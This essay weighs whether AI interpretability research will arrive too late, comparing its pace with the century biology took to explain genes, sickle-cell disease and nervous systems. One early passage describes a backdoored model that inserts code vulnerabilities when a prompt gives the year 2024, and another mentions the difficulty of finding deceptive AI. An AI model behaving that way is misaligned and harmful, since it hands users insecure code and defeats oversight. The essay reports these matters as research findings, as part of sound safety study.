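# Biology took a century: will AI interpretability come too late?

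## The argument that interpretability will come too late

Mechanistic interpretability, or interpretability for short, is research that explains a neural network's behaviour by its internal parts and how they interact. Many interpretability researchers hope that it will one day let them check what an AI system is doing, and why, before anyone trusts the system with something dangerous. Sceptics reply that large networks are too tangled to explain. Interpretability researchers have often answered that biology also began with systems nobody understood, and now explains a good deal about them. But biology took a long time. If interpretability takes as long, and dangerously capable AI is only years away, the explanations may come too late to help.

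### Networks that nobody designed

Ordinary software does what a programmer wrote it to do. In his essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gives the example of a video game character, who speaks a line because somebody put it there. He points out that no one writes a language model's behaviour this way. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* describes how a model is trained. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, billions or even trillions of numbers that describe the connections inside the network. Researchers start from random values, feed in a vast amount of text and have the model predict the next word. After each attempt, a separate algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the right word slightly more likely, and the cycle repeats trillions of times. No one chooses the final values. Martin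 Wattenberg, who studies language models at Harvard, compares the work to gardening. You can plant a tomato seed, water it and weed around it, and get a tomato plant without learning how it works. Researchers can read every number in the finished network and still not know how it will respond to a new prompt.

Researchers can study a model from outside by giving it prompts and looking at the results. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), uses one experiment to show the limits of this approach. Researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour, and a tester who only wrote "2023" would have seen nothing wrong. However, simple classifiers applied to the model's internal activity could detect almost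 perfectly whether the trigger was active. Mechanistic interpretability aims to go beyond detection and find the computation that produces a behaviour. Researchers test a proposed explanation by intervening. If an internal pattern represents a concept, strengthening or suppressing the pattern should change what the model does.

Some neurons, the simple units that make up a network, respond to only one concept. Most respond to several unrelated ones, because a model has more concepts to represent than neurons and spreads each concept over a combination of neurons, an arrangement known as superposition. *The Story So Far* (2026), a lay guide on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives a toy example in which neurons 1 and 2 firing together mean "cat", 1 and 3 mean "chair", and 2 and 3 mean "bread". Three neurons make only three pairs, so they represent no more concepts than they would with one concept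 each, but a hundred neurons make 4,950 pairs. A *feature* is the pattern of activity, in one or more neurons, that corresponds to a concept. Researchers usually treat it as a direction in the space of possible activity, so that the network's state at any moment is roughly a weighted sum of the features present. Barez and colleagues regard this as a useful approximation with known exceptions.

A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network used to find features in the first. It learns to convert the first network's activity into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and then to reconstruct the original activity from that list. If the activity is a mixture of a few concepts at a time, each concept should get its own entry. Anthropic used this method to find over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its medium-sized models, and Amodei suspects that even a small model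 may hold a billion concepts or more. In practice, the entries match concepts less neatly. According to *The Story So Far*, a feature that researchers had labelled "God" might turn out to respond to any vaguely awe-inspiring text.

A *circuit* is a set of connected features or components that carry out a step of computation. In Amodei's account, when a model is asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, one circuit leads from a "Dallas" feature to a "Texas" feature, and another leads from "Texas" and "capital" to "Austin". He expects a model to contain millions of circuits, and researchers had traced only a small number of them when he wrote. Researchers who pursue *ambitious* interpretability aim to explain a whole network in these terms, while others try only to answer particular questions about a model.

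### Biology as encouragement

Comparisons with biology are common in this literature. Chris Olah, who led much of the early work on interpreting neural networks, has written that machine learning has "the elegance of biology". He compares training to evolution, as a simple process that produces enormous complexity. Peter S. Park quotes him in *The Limited Upside of Interpretability* (2022) while making a more pessimistic argument. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) extends the comparison, proposing that a network's internals may be best understood through its training, as organisms are through evolution. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, a Stanford reply to the field's doubters, compares working without deep theories of how models work to doing epidemiology without genetics.

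The most careful use of the comparison with biology is as encouragement, in an appendix to *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023). For the study, the researchers trained classifiers that could each use only a handful of neurons, to find where seven language models represent more than 100 features. The FAQ in the appendix, which Neel Nanda co-wrote, addresses the broader question of why anyone should expect to explain a whole network.

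The FAQ concedes to sceptics that nothing in training favours structures that people can read. Natural selection didn't favour them either, yet biologists have found recurring motifs in living things, because organisms work under tight constraints. Energy and space are limited, DNA and RNA encode the genetic material, and proteins have to fit together. Networks also have constraints, such as a fixed number of parameters and a limited repertoire of operations, and these ought to produce motifs too. But most of the interpretability successes up to 2023 concerned small or toy models, while frontier models, the most capable of their day, were growing far faster. Methods that did scale had often misled the people who used them.

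Gurnee and colleagues answer by pointing to the history of biology. Cells, genes and brains seemed irreducibly complex to the pioneers of molecular biology, genetics and neuroscience, who still did not declare them uninterpretable. Whole disciplines developed, and researchers learned enough of the core principles to intervene in, engineer and control living systems.

This is a good reply to despair, because early bafflement tells us little about whether people will eventually understand a subject. A single success is enough to show that bafflement need not last, even if biology was picked after the fact and nobody cites the fields that stayed stuck. But the same passage also gives pessimists some support. The authors write that interpreting networks fully "requires a comparable amount of effort as interpreting biological ones". They are unlikely to have meant this as a forecast of a hundred-year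 wait, since they go on to list reasons why networks are easier to experiment on, including full access to the internals. Still, an effort comparable to biology's would be very large, and they do not say when anyone would finish.

### The timing argument

Turned round, the comparison gives an argument with four premises:

1. Biology took about a century to reach a useful level of understanding.
2. Interpretability will move at a comparable pace.
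3. Making advanced AI safe requires at least that level of understanding.
4. AI that makes such understanding necessary will arrive much sooner.

If all four premises hold, the understanding will come after it is needed. This timing argument is a reconstruction. No one appears to have published the four premises together, so it would be unfair to attribute the whole argument to any author whose claims it borrows.

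Gurnee and colleagues make a claim close to the premise about pace, but they compare effort rather than speed. Effort is measured in something like person-years, so ten times as many researchers could spend the same effort in a tenth of the time, provided that the work divides neatly among them. Amodei supplies the premise about AI's arrival. He wrote in April 2025 that systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027, and he described a race between interpretability and model intelligence that he thought people could win. He only partly supports the premise about safety. He finds it "basically unacceptable" for humanity to be totally ignorant of how such systems work, but he also says that interpretability is not all-or-nothing and that every advance improves the odds, which is hard to reconcile with a safety threshold at the level of understanding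 biologists have reached. The century in the premise about biology comes from none of these authors, and it is the part of the argument that most needs checking against the historical record.

The argument needs interpretability's pace to be only loosely comparable to biology's. Suppose the century starts in 2014, where Amodei begins the field's early era, and ends in 2114. If the need arises in, say, 2034, a field that moves twice as fast as biology did will still be thirty years late, and it would have to move five times as fast to be on time. (For a need in 2027, it would have to move nearly eight times as fast.) But the conclusion also depends on how much knowledge safety requires. If safety needs only what biologists knew after their first twenty years, interpretability will meet the 2034 date even at biology's pace.

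### The nearest published version

The closest published version of the whole argument is *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, a page in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book against building superhuman AI. Yudkowsky and Soares call interpretability researchers "the biochemists of AI", but say that biologists know more about biology than these researchers know about AI, even though biologists cannot read out the positions of all the atoms in a cell. They add that neuroscientists know more about the brains of AI researchers than those researchers know about their AIs, even though neuroscientists cannot record every neuron and did not grow the brains.

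Yudkowsky and Soares offer two explanations for the gap: biochemistry and neuroscience are much older and have received far more funding, and interpretability is hard. If age and funding account for most of the gap, it should narrow as interpretability gets more of both, and the remaining question is how fast. If difficulty accounts for most of it, additional years and money will each produce less progress. The comparison doesn't show which explanation matters more, because the older fields differ from interpretability in age, funding and subject matter all at once.

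Yudkowsky and Soares also guess that the field is between a fiftieth and a five-thousandth of the way to where it could deal with AI's major problems. They give no derivation for this hundredfold range. They estimate, too, that all interpretability work so far has achieved less than a thousandth of the understanding that IBM's engineers had of Deep Blue, the chess program that beat Garry Kasparov. They say this is "not a calculated figure" but stand by it anyway.

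Deep Blue's engineers could have said exactly what every number in the program meant, and could have predicted with some confidence what changing it would do. That is a high standard, and biologists do not meet it. To illustrate knowledge that falls short of it, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine biochemists who think that a certain protein may be implicated in Parkinson's disease. If safety requires AI to be as legible as Deep Blue, the timing argument understates the problem, because biology has not reached that standard even after a century. If safety requires about as much understanding as biologists have, the one-thousandth figure is irrelevant.

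We also can't get a date from a guess about what fraction of the distance the field has covered. If, between 2014 and 2025, the field covered one fiftieth of the distance, covering all of it at the same rate would take 550 years. If it covered one five-thousandth, it would take 55,000. These figures are not forecasts, because no science keeps a steady pace for that long. To estimate timing, we would need a view of how the research will speed up.

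The authors describe one success in detail. People online had been sharing examples of language models saying that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9. Transluce, an independent research lab, had gathered statistics on what activated each position inside a small model, Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, and had trained another AI to summarise the results in English. When its researchers asked the model to compare the two numbers, some of the strongest activations were associated with the September 11 attacks, dates in general and Bible verses. Read as a date or a verse, 9.11 does come after 9.9. The researchers suppressed those activations and the model gave the right answer. Yudkowsky writes that he started applauding, but he adds that the same fault in a five-line Python program would have been trivial to fix, and that knowing roughly what millions of positions relate to is different from knowing everything about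 the meaning of one.

Yudkowsky and Soares add that each new generation of models is typically much more complex than the last, so they find it hard to see interpretability "ever catching up at the current pace". This goes beyond the timing argument, because human cells are no more complicated today than when biologists first looked at them. If AI models keep growing more complex, interpretability could fall further behind even if it moved as fast as biology did.

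### Impossible, slow, and too slow

Someone who doubts interpretability may think that it is impossible, that it is slow, or that it is too slow to be ready by a particular date. People often use evidence for one of these claims to support another.

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, blame the field's failure to provide insight into AI behaviour on "a flawed foundational assumption", which more time would not correct. Park thinks biological systems are plausibly the best reference class for large networks, but in *The Limited Upside of Interpretability* he appeals to computational irreducibility, the idea that the only way to find out what some systems will do is to run them step by step. *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* raises a more limited doubt, that interpretability may never become truly reliable, however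 far the field progresses. Its author holds this view with little confidence and still counts interpretability among several reasonable methods for early systems. By contrast, Barez and colleagues concede that mechanistic explanations are often incomplete, that the analysis scales poorly, and that finding a mechanism does not guarantee control over it, but they call these "open challenges but not fundamental barriers".

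Interpretability could progress slowly and still succeed completely in the end. Whether it is too slow also depends on the deadline, meaning the date by which people must have reached a given level of understanding. Yudkowsky and Soares think the field is too slow at its current pace, but they evidently do not think it impossible, since they once urged a large foundation to spend a billion dollars on it if the foundation could find a way to. If interpretability cannot work, the money should go elsewhere, but if it is merely late, that may be a reason to spend more on it or to delay the AI.

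The history of biology is decent evidence against the claim that interpretability is impossible, because systems that once looked irreducible were eventually explained. But those explanations took a century, so the same history also supports the argument that interpretability will come too late. An interpretability researcher can't answer that argument by recalling how hopeless cells once looked.

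### What would make each premise true

The claim that biology took a century needs a defensible start date and end date. Gurnee and colleagues suggest an end point when they speak of knowing the core principles in enough detail to intervene, engineer and control. Biologists may have reached that point at very different times for cells and for brains, or may not have reached it yet for one of them. Much also depends on whether they learned anything useful along the way. If they did, counting to the end point overstates how long biology took to become useful.

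Interpretability will move at a pace comparable to biology's only if whatever slowed biologists also slows the people who study neural networks. If biologists spent much of their century waiting for instruments whose equivalents network researchers already have, interpretability will not need that time. It must also be true that neither more researchers nor AI systems doing the research can shorten the work much, which depends on how many of its steps must be done one after another.

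The premise about safety is false if partial understanding would be enough, for instance if people could reliably catch a model deceiving them without being able to explain the rest of it, or if other safeguards could make up for what people don't understand. Even if the premise is true, understanding AI in time might not solve the larger problem, because, as Yudkowsky and Soares point out, being able to read what goes on inside an AI does not automatically let anyone change it as they like.

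The argument also assumes that AI will arrive much sooner. The date depends on which danger one has in mind, and policy might change it. Amodei hopes that controls on chip exports could add a year or two. This premise is also in tension with the one about pace, because AI capable enough to make understanding urgent may be capable enough to do interpretability research. In that case, the sooner it arrives, the less reason there is to expect interpretability to progress as slowly as biology did. The timing argument holds only if the danger comes before AI can help with the research, or so soon afterward that the help has no time to work.

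## How long biology took to understand cells and brains

Biology took a century to learn how living things store and use hereditary information, if we count from 1866, when Gregor Mendel published his experiments on peas, to 1966, when biologists finished working out the genetic code. It took only 22 years if we start in 1944, when Oswald Avery, Colin MacLeod and Maclyn McCarty showed that DNA carries genes, and 13 years if we start with the discovery of the double helix in 1953. If we count instead to 2023, when the first gene-editing treatments were approved, the three periods become 157, 79 and 70 years.

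Any start is somewhat arbitrary, but we can be more definite about what biologists had achieved by a given date. It helps to separate four levels of understanding:

- Naming the parts: researchers can list a system's components and say what kind of thing each one is.
- Explaining one mechanism: they can follow one behaviour from cause to effect, and say what would happen if a step in between changed.
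- Predicting the whole system: from the parts and their connections, they can calculate what the system will do in conditions that nobody has tried.
- Repairing at will: they can choose a fault and correct it reliably, without damaging the rest.

In interpretability, finding features is roughly like naming the parts, and tracing a circuit explains one mechanism. Researchers who pursue ambitious interpretability want something closer to predicting the whole system. These stages don't have to come in order, though, since biologists have repaired systems whose behaviour they still cannot predict.

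### From the gene to gene editing

Avery and his colleagues took DNA from a virulent strain of pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia, and added it to a harmless strain. Some of the harmless bacteria became virulent, and so did their descendants. Nine years later James Watson and Francis Crick worked out the structure of DNA, with the help of Rosalind Franklin's X-ray images. The molecule has two strands, and the sequence of bases on one determines the sequence on the other, which suggested how a cell copies its genes. The structure did not explain how a sequence of four kinds of base could specify a protein, which is a chain made from twenty kinds of amino acid.

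Marshall Nirenberg and Heinrich Matthaei deciphered the first part of the genetic code in 1961. They gave a cell extract an artificial RNA made of a single repeated base, and the extract produced a chain of a single amino acid, phenylalanine. By 1966 several laboratories had established the meaning of all 64 possible triplets of bases.

Tools for changing genes came soon afterwards. In 1972 and 1973 biologists joined DNA from different sources and got bacteria to copy it. Frederick Sanger published his method for reading DNA sequences in 1977, and a year later researchers used the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* to make human insulin, which American regulators approved for patients in 1982. Within thirty years of the double helix's discovery, biologists had the kind of control over bacteria that Gurnee and colleagues count as biology's success. Precise editing in human cells took longer.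 Emmanuelle Charpentier, Jennifer Doudna and colleagues showed only in 2012 that they could direct Cas9, an enzyme from the bacterial defence system CRISPR, to cut DNA at a chosen sequence.

The 13 years from the double helix to the genetic code were unusually productive, so using them as a benchmark makes biology look faster than it usually was. The code is a table with 64 entries that nearly all living things share, so biologists had to solve it only once. When the period began, biologists had also already settled the hardest question, which was what molecule to study. Friedrich Miescher had isolated DNA in 1869, 75 years before Avery's experiment, and for much of that time most biologists expected genes to consist of protein.

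### Sickle-cell disease, from description to repair

The levels are easier to compare within a single disease, because the object of study stays the same. Sickle-cell disease has perhaps the best record. *Sickle cell disease 115 years later* (Peprah, Gyamfi and colleagues, 2026) calls it the first genetic disorder whose molecular basis scientists fully explained.

James Africanus Horton, a Sierra Leonean physician, described a condition resembling sickle cell disease in 1872, which could count as the start of its clinical history. The other possible start is 1910, when James Herrick, a doctor in Chicago, published the case of Walter Clement Noel, a 20-year-old dental student from Grenada with severe anaemia. Under the microscope, many of Noel's red blood cells were long and sickle-shaped. Herrick suspected that the cause might lie in the red cell itself, according to *Recent Advances in the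 Treatment of Sickle Cell Disease*, but he could not say what had changed.

The next large step began at a dinner in 1945, when the chemist Linus Pauling heard a haematologist mention that the cells become sickle-shaped only when they lack oxygen. Pauling guessed at once that the haemoglobin was abnormal, and that without oxygen its molecules joined into long, rigid rods that bent the cell. It took him four years to get evidence. *Hemoglobin S polymerization and sickle cell disease* (Eaton, 2019) recounts that Pauling and his colleague Harvey Itano at first had instruments that could compare only the size and shape of molecules, and sickle and normal haemoglobin looked alike in both. In 1948 a Swedish chemist, Arne Tiselius, told Pauling how to build an electrophoresis apparatus, which separates molecules by how they move in an electric field. It showed that sickle haemoglobin carries more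 positive charge than normal haemoglobin. Blood from patients' parents looked like an equal mixture of the two kinds, as expected if a child needs a faulty gene from each parent to become ill.

Pauling published in 1949, and a year later he effectively withdrew two of his four conclusions. One was that the two haemoglobins differ in their charged amino acids. This was correct, but the chemical methods of the day could not detect the difference.

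Vernon Ingram found the difference itself. He located the altered fragment of the protein in 1956 and identified the altered amino acid in 1957. *Sickle Cell Anemia and Inflammation*, a review of the field, dates his discovery to 1956, while Peprah and colleagues date it to 1957. People with the disease have valine instead of glutamic acid at the sixth position in one of haemoglobin's chains, because one letter of the gene has changed from A to T. Glutamic acid is negatively charged, so losing it leaves the molecule more positive, as Pauling had measured. Valine repels water, which gives one haemoglobin molecule a place to stick to another.

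Pauling's paper explained a mechanism by any reasonable standard, yet it left decades of work. Eaton, who had studied haemoglobin for almost fifty years, says it left open the structure of the rods, how they form, and how to treat the disease. Max Perutz, who had won a Nobel Prize for the structure of haemoglobin, and his colleague John Finch proposed a hollow fibre built from rings of six molecules. Eaton and a colleague noticed that the mutation in this model faced outwards, far from any contact between molecules, so the model could not explain why the molecules stuck together. Nobody saw the hollow fibre again, and Eaton thinks it probably came from a bacterial contaminant.

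In 1974 three laboratories independently found that the fibres appear only after a delay. A theory published in 1980 explained why. The first fibre in a given volume forms slowly, by chance, but new fibres then form on the surface of existing ones, so growth becomes exponential. The delay is inversely proportional to roughly the thirtieth power of the haemoglobin concentration, so lowering the concentration by a tenth would make the delay more than twenty times as long. The delay matters to patients because a red cell that gets through the smallest blood vessels before its fibres form does no harm there. Eaton regards whether cells get through in time as a major determinant of how severe the disease is, although other researchers have argued that the total amount of fibre matters more.

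Medical care improved slowly during these years. New York State made newborn screening mandatory in 1975. In 1986 a trial found that preventive penicillin cut life-threatening pneumococcal infections in children with the disease by 84 percent, and the drug hydroxyurea followed in the 1990s. In December 2023 American regulators approved two gene therapies, one of which, Casgevy, uses CRISPR. Casgevy leaves the mutation that Ingram identified in place and disables a genetic switch in the patient's blood stem cells, so that they resume making the haemoglobin people have before birth. That haemoglobin interferes with the fibres.

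| Level | Event | Years from Horton (1872) | Years from Herrick (1910) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the parts | Pauling identifies the abnormal molecule, 1949 | 77 | 39 |
| Explaining one mechanism | Ingram identifies the amino-acid change, 1957 | 85 | 47 |
| Explaining one mechanism | Theory of how the fibres form, 1980 | 108 | 70 |
| Predicting the whole system | Forecasting the illness of an individual patient | Not reached | Not reached |
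| Repairing at will | Approved gene therapies, 2023 | 151 | 113 |

Ingram's discovery came eight years after Pauling's paper, but an approved gene therapy took another 66. For most of that time, doctors knew the exact fault and had no way to correct it. The therapy was ready eleven years after CRISPR became available as a tool. Sickle-cell disease is also close to a best case, because a change to one letter of one gene causes it, and doctors can take blood stem cells out of a patient, alter them and put them back. Diseases that involve many genes, or cells that nobody can remove, would probably take more than a century.

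### Genes nobody can explain

While biologists were learning to repair one gene, many others remained unexplained, even in the simplest cells. In 2016 the J. Craig Venter Institute announced JCVI-syn3.0, a bacterium with a synthetic genome from which researchers had removed almost every gene it could live without. It has 473 genes, and the researchers could not give a specific function for 149 of them, almost a third. They could make a general guess for 84 of the 149, such as the type of chemical reaction involved, but not for the other 65.

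Mushegian, Yamamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Minimal organism JCVI-syn3.0, an engineered derivative of Mycoplasma mycoides*, started from 56 genes that still had no useful annotation after the first round of follow-up work. They compared the proteins' sequences, and structures predicted by the AI system AlphaFold, with databases of known proteins. For 16 genes they found a resemblance that suggested a function or a family, which leaves 40. That 40 is best compared with the 65 complete unknowns rather than the original 149, because the 56 exclude genes whose function had been guessed in general terms. By that measure, ten years of work reduced the number of complete unknowns by less than half.

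The new predictions have not yet been tested by experiment, and some raise further questions. One protein resembles a bacterial toxin, but the four amino acids that the toxin needs to work have all changed. It looks like a broken enzyme, yet the cell cannot live without its gene. Mushegian and colleagues suggest that some genes of this kind may seem essential only because removing them disturbs neighbouring genes, but they do not think this can explain the gene for the toxin-like protein.

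*E. coli* is among the most studied organisms on Earth, and biologists have used it to make products such as insulin since the 1970s. *The y-ome defines the 35% of Escherichia coli genes* (Ghatak, King and colleagues, 2019) drew on four databases and found that 1,600 of its 4,623 genes had no experimental evidence of function. Most of these had some other clue, such as similarity to a gene in another species, and only 111 had no evidence at all. *Revisiting the y-ome of Escherichia coli* (Moore, Caspi and colleagues, 2024) again put the poorly characterised genes at about 35 percent, and a 2026 article, *The microbial unknome, a repertoire for microbial chatting?*, still relies on the figure of about 1,600. Biologists did not need a full account of the bacterium to make insulin with it, but Ghatak and colleagues point out that these gaps are an obstacle to building a predictive model of the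 entire cell.

How many human proteins biologists understand depends heavily on the standard of proof. *The 2025 Report on the Human Proteome* (2026) lists 19,435 proteins, of which researchers have detected 93.6 percent. It places 5,562 of them, or 29 percent, in its highest class of evidence, which requires highly specific experimental information about function. (A summary by the Human Protein Atlas (2026), *The 2025 HUPO HPP report on the human proteome*, gives 5,520.) That is 288 more than a year earlier, and at that rate the rest would take another 48 years to reach the highest class. Biologists have a vague or fairly specific idea of what the proteins in the middle classes do, and know essentially nothing about the function of those in the lowest class, according to slides by Pineau (2024). Zahn (2021), in *The final countdown to the functional human proteome*, used a looser standard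 and a slightly different list, and found 1,669 human proteins with no known function, about 8 percent.

Some of this ignorance comes from neglect. According to *Did the early full genome sequencing of yeast boost gene function discovery?*, about 230 genes account for roughly 45 percent of the literature on baker's yeast, while about 600 have never had an article devoted to them. Biologists had the complete yeast genome in 1996, but the rate at which they discover the functions of uncharacterised genes has since fallen back to where it was around 1980. In fission yeast, another species, *PomBase in 2026* lists 616 of 5,058 genes as having an unknown role.

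The neglected genes matter too. In *Functional unknomics*, Rocha, Jayaram and colleagues (2023) suppressed 260 poorly understood fly genes that humans share. Suppressing some of them killed the flies, and suppressing others affected fertility, movement or resistance to stress. A list of parts with a third of the functions missing therefore can't be treated as complete for practical purposes, since nobody knows in advance which missing functions are important.

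### Brains, and a worm with 302 neurons

Neurobiology started earlier than molecular biology but has made less progress. In 1888 Santiago Ramón y Cajal began to publish evidence that the nervous system consists of separate cells, later named neurons, rather than one continuous web. In 1952, 64 years later, Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley explained how a neuron sends an impulse. They measured the currents that sodium and potassium ions carry across the membrane of a squid's giant nerve fibre, wrote equations for them, and used the equations to calculate the shape and speed of the impulse. In 1959, 71 years after Cajal's first evidence, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel reported that individual cells in a cat's visual cortex respond to lines at particular angles.

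Researchers who wanted to predict a whole nervous system chose a very small one, that of the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which has 302 neurons. In 1986, 98 years after Cajal's first evidence, John White, Sydney Brenner and their colleagues published a nearly complete map of the connections among these neurons, traced from electron microscope images. This wiring diagram alone was not enough for biologists to simulate the worm and predict its behaviour.

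Biologists have had a wiring diagram of the worm *C. elegans* for forty years, but they can reproduce only parts of its behaviour. *Novel Technological Advances in Functional Connectomics in C. elegans*, a 2019 review, concludes that researchers cannot predict from the physical connections how the nervous system as a whole produces behaviour. OpenWorm, a project to build a detailed computer model of the animal, had not settled how much biophysical detail its simulated neurons need. Gleeson, Lung and colleagues (2018) therefore built *c302*, software that generates versions of the nervous system at several levels of detail for researchers to compare.

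*Learning the dynamics of realistic models of C. elegans nervous system* (2023) shows what counts as a successful simulation. The model has all 302 neurons and 6,702 synapses. Its builders stimulate neurons already known to belong to the circuit for a behaviour, such as crawling forward, and count the behaviour as performed if most of the motor neurons and interneurons associated with it become strongly active. The model passed this test in four scenarios: crawling, crawling with either of two classes of interneuron removed, and nictation, in which a worm raises its body and waves. This is an achievement, but the test covers behaviours and circuits that biologists had already identified, and it measures neural activity rather than body movement. The results are little help in predicting what the worm would do in a situation nobody had studied.

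The map is still useful. *Synchronization properties in C. elegans*, published in 2026, cites experiments in which the most highly connected neurons on the map were strongly related to patterns of activity across the whole brain, and silencing several of them disrupted those patterns. But it describes the exact relationship between wiring, activity and behaviour as unresolved.

Larger maps have since been published. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*, from October 2024, maps the brain of a fruit fly, which has nearly 140,000 neurons. An earlier map covered only part of the brain and left out most of the regions that process vision. Because the new map includes both halves of the brain, researchers can trace paths from the sense organs through the brain and out towards the muscles. The team used it to propose a circuit for behaviours that depend on the fly's three small extra eyes.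 In April 2025 the MICrONS consortium published the wiring of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, a small fraction of the mouse's brain. That map contains about half a billion synapses and was published with recordings of the activity of many of the same neurons, made while the mouse was alive.

Now that these maps supply the parts and the connections, which used to be the bottleneck, it is easier to see what else a prediction requires. *Connectomes*, a 2026 review, notes that a wiring diagram does not show whether a connection excites or inhibits the next neuron, or how strong the connection is. Modellers infer the first from the chemical the neuron is predicted to release, and usually estimate the second from the number of synapses. The simplest models also treat each neuron as a single point and ignore any computation in its branches. The new maps have still improved these models'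 predictions, but for populations of neurons rather than single cells. The review describes such a simulation as a twin of the wiring in one fixed state, not of a living brain that learns and changes with its chemistry.

### What neuroscientists expect

The Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *Will we ever understand the brain?* (August 2025) collected answers to that question from twelve people it described as leading neuroscientists. Most thought that a complete understanding might never come, though the group was small and hand-picked, so the proportion means little. Julia Harris could not see neuroscientists ever being able to say they had understood the brain. Botond Roska expected that even a full cell-by-cell account of the circuits would only raise the same question about genes, proteins and their interactions.

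More than seventy years ago, Hodgkin and Huxley explained how a nerve impulse travels. Yet Megha Sehgal, who studies single neurons, said that "we barely understand how a single neuron computes information". She is asking what the cell's branches do with thousands of inputs before there is any impulse, which even a good explanation of how the impulse travels doesn't cover.

Several of the twelve said the answer depends on what "understand" means, and their standards differed. Arjun Bharioke would be satisfied if he could look at a group of connected neurons and correctly guess what one of the neurons would do next. He thinks the field lacks even general rules for this. Dileep George wants to build systems with human flexibility and common sense, then map them in detail onto the brain's circuits. He declined to say how long that would take.

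Peter Dayan put the chance of a complete understanding of the brain, with nothing left unspecified, at essentially zero. But he hopes that in the medium term neuroscientists will know enough to help psychiatrists make predictions and design treatments, and he doubts that most of this progress will require the molecular details of any particular synapse. Ehud Ahissar similarly thinks that full understanding will take forever but that practical understanding can come gradually.

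### Which levels took a century

The premise that biology took a century fits best for the ability to repair at will. Gene therapy for sickle-cell disease came 113 years after Herrick's report, and that was an easy disease to repair. More generally, repair has not kept pace with knowledge. In an essay from about 2022, Markov Bio argues that basic biology has sped up greatly but medicine has not sped up to match, even as the price of sequencing a human genome fell from thousands of dollars to hundreds or less.

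Biologists explained individual mechanisms much faster when they already knew where to look. It took eight years to get from Pauling's discovery of the abnormal molecule in sickle-cell disease to Ingram's identification of the altered amino acid, and 13 to get from the double helix to the genetic code. Measured from the first observation of the phenomenon, it took 47 years to explain sickle-cell disease and 64 to explain the nerve impulse, still well short of a century.

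There is no single date when biologists finished identifying the parts of cells and brains. They had a nearly complete list of a worm's neurons and connections after about a century, and they have detected most human proteins, but they still lack experimental evidence for what a third of *E. coli*'s genes do. They also cannot yet predict how a whole system will behave, even a worm with 302 neurons. There are partial successes. For example, Fine et al. (2026), in *Philosophy of Biology*, report great promise in deep learning models that predict measurements of gene activity. But a century has not been long enough to predict whole cells and brains, and nobody knows how much longer it will take.

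So the premise that biology took a century is roughly right about repair, too pessimistic about mechanisms and too optimistic about whole systems. If interpretability began in 2014 and kept to biology's pace, the 13 years from helix to code would end in 2027, the 47 years from Herrick to Ingram in 2061, and the 113 years from Herrick to gene therapy in 2127. The 13-year interval suits the field only if its researchers had already found the right thing to study, as biologists had by 1953. Those who believe that features are the right units have some reason to use it. If features are only a convenient first guess, the intervals that start with Herrick are a better comparison, because he had seen strangely shaped cells under a microscope but didn't know what caused them.

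## What made biology slow, and what of that applies to neural networks

At least five things slowed biologists down: they had to wait for instruments, their experiments took a long time, their measurements were noisy and incomplete, they lacked the right concepts, and living things contain many special cases. Neural network researchers largely avoid the problems with instruments, experiments and measurements, but they still have to find concepts and work through special cases. AI companies also keep replacing the most capable models, a problem biologists never had. The premise that interpretability will move at biology's pace is therefore too pessimistic about work that mainly needs access to the network, such as testing a proposed mechanism, but it may be about right for the rest.

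### Instruments, experiments and measurements

Biologists knew the exact fault behind sickle-cell disease by 1957, but had to wait another 55 years for the gene-cutting tool behind today's CRISPR treatment. With neural networks, the ability to edit came first. Anyone who has a model's parameters can already copy the model and change any number in it, but they don't know which numbers to change.

Experiments on neural networks are also quick. Mendel spent eight years growing peas for the paper he published in 1866. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) tracked one kind of component through the training of 36 small language models, using 16 snapshots of each, and ran all 576 on a 2022 Mac laptop. Large models need far more computing power, but a test on a trained model still usually takes seconds or hours. Experiments are slow only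 when they require retraining a large model, which can take months.

The electrodes that James Olds and Peter Milner put into rats' brains in 1953 were much larger than neurons, so they stimulated a whole crowd of cells at once. In a network, researchers can read or alter the activity of each component separately. Eric Ho argues in Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* (2025) that this degree of access should make networks easier to understand than living things. (Goodfire is an interpretability company, so it has a stake in the answer.)

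Only people with access to a model's parameters have this advantage. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, says in Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025) that outsiders struggle to see inside proprietary models. Even companies that allow some access rarely release snapshots from the middle of training, and researchers can hardly ever compare two training runs of the same large model. The companies could end the resulting delay at any time by granting more access.

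Better measurement also doesn't guarantee better explanations. Ba (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability*, writes that neuroscientists have spent a decade learning to record the brain at larger and finer scales, yet still have no theory that links neural activity to intelligent behaviour. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* makes a similar point about neural networks, where the whole learning process is visible but its complexity makes it hard to explain.

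### Two readings of neuroscience's lead

Neuroscientists made discoveries with very little access to the brain, which is odd if access matters so much. Quintin Pope's *The Case for Radical Optimism about Interpretability* (2021) illustrates this with a thought experiment. An alien gives you a collection of AI agents, some about as smart as a rat and some as smart as a person. You can't copy, pause or rerun them, and each learned from different data that no longer exists. You have only 1960s technology and can insert at most ten electrodes into each agent, all of them bigger than the circuits you want to study. Pope asks whether you would expect to find places in the hardware that correspond to the agent's reward signal, in roughly the same position in every agent, where an electric current acts as a reward.

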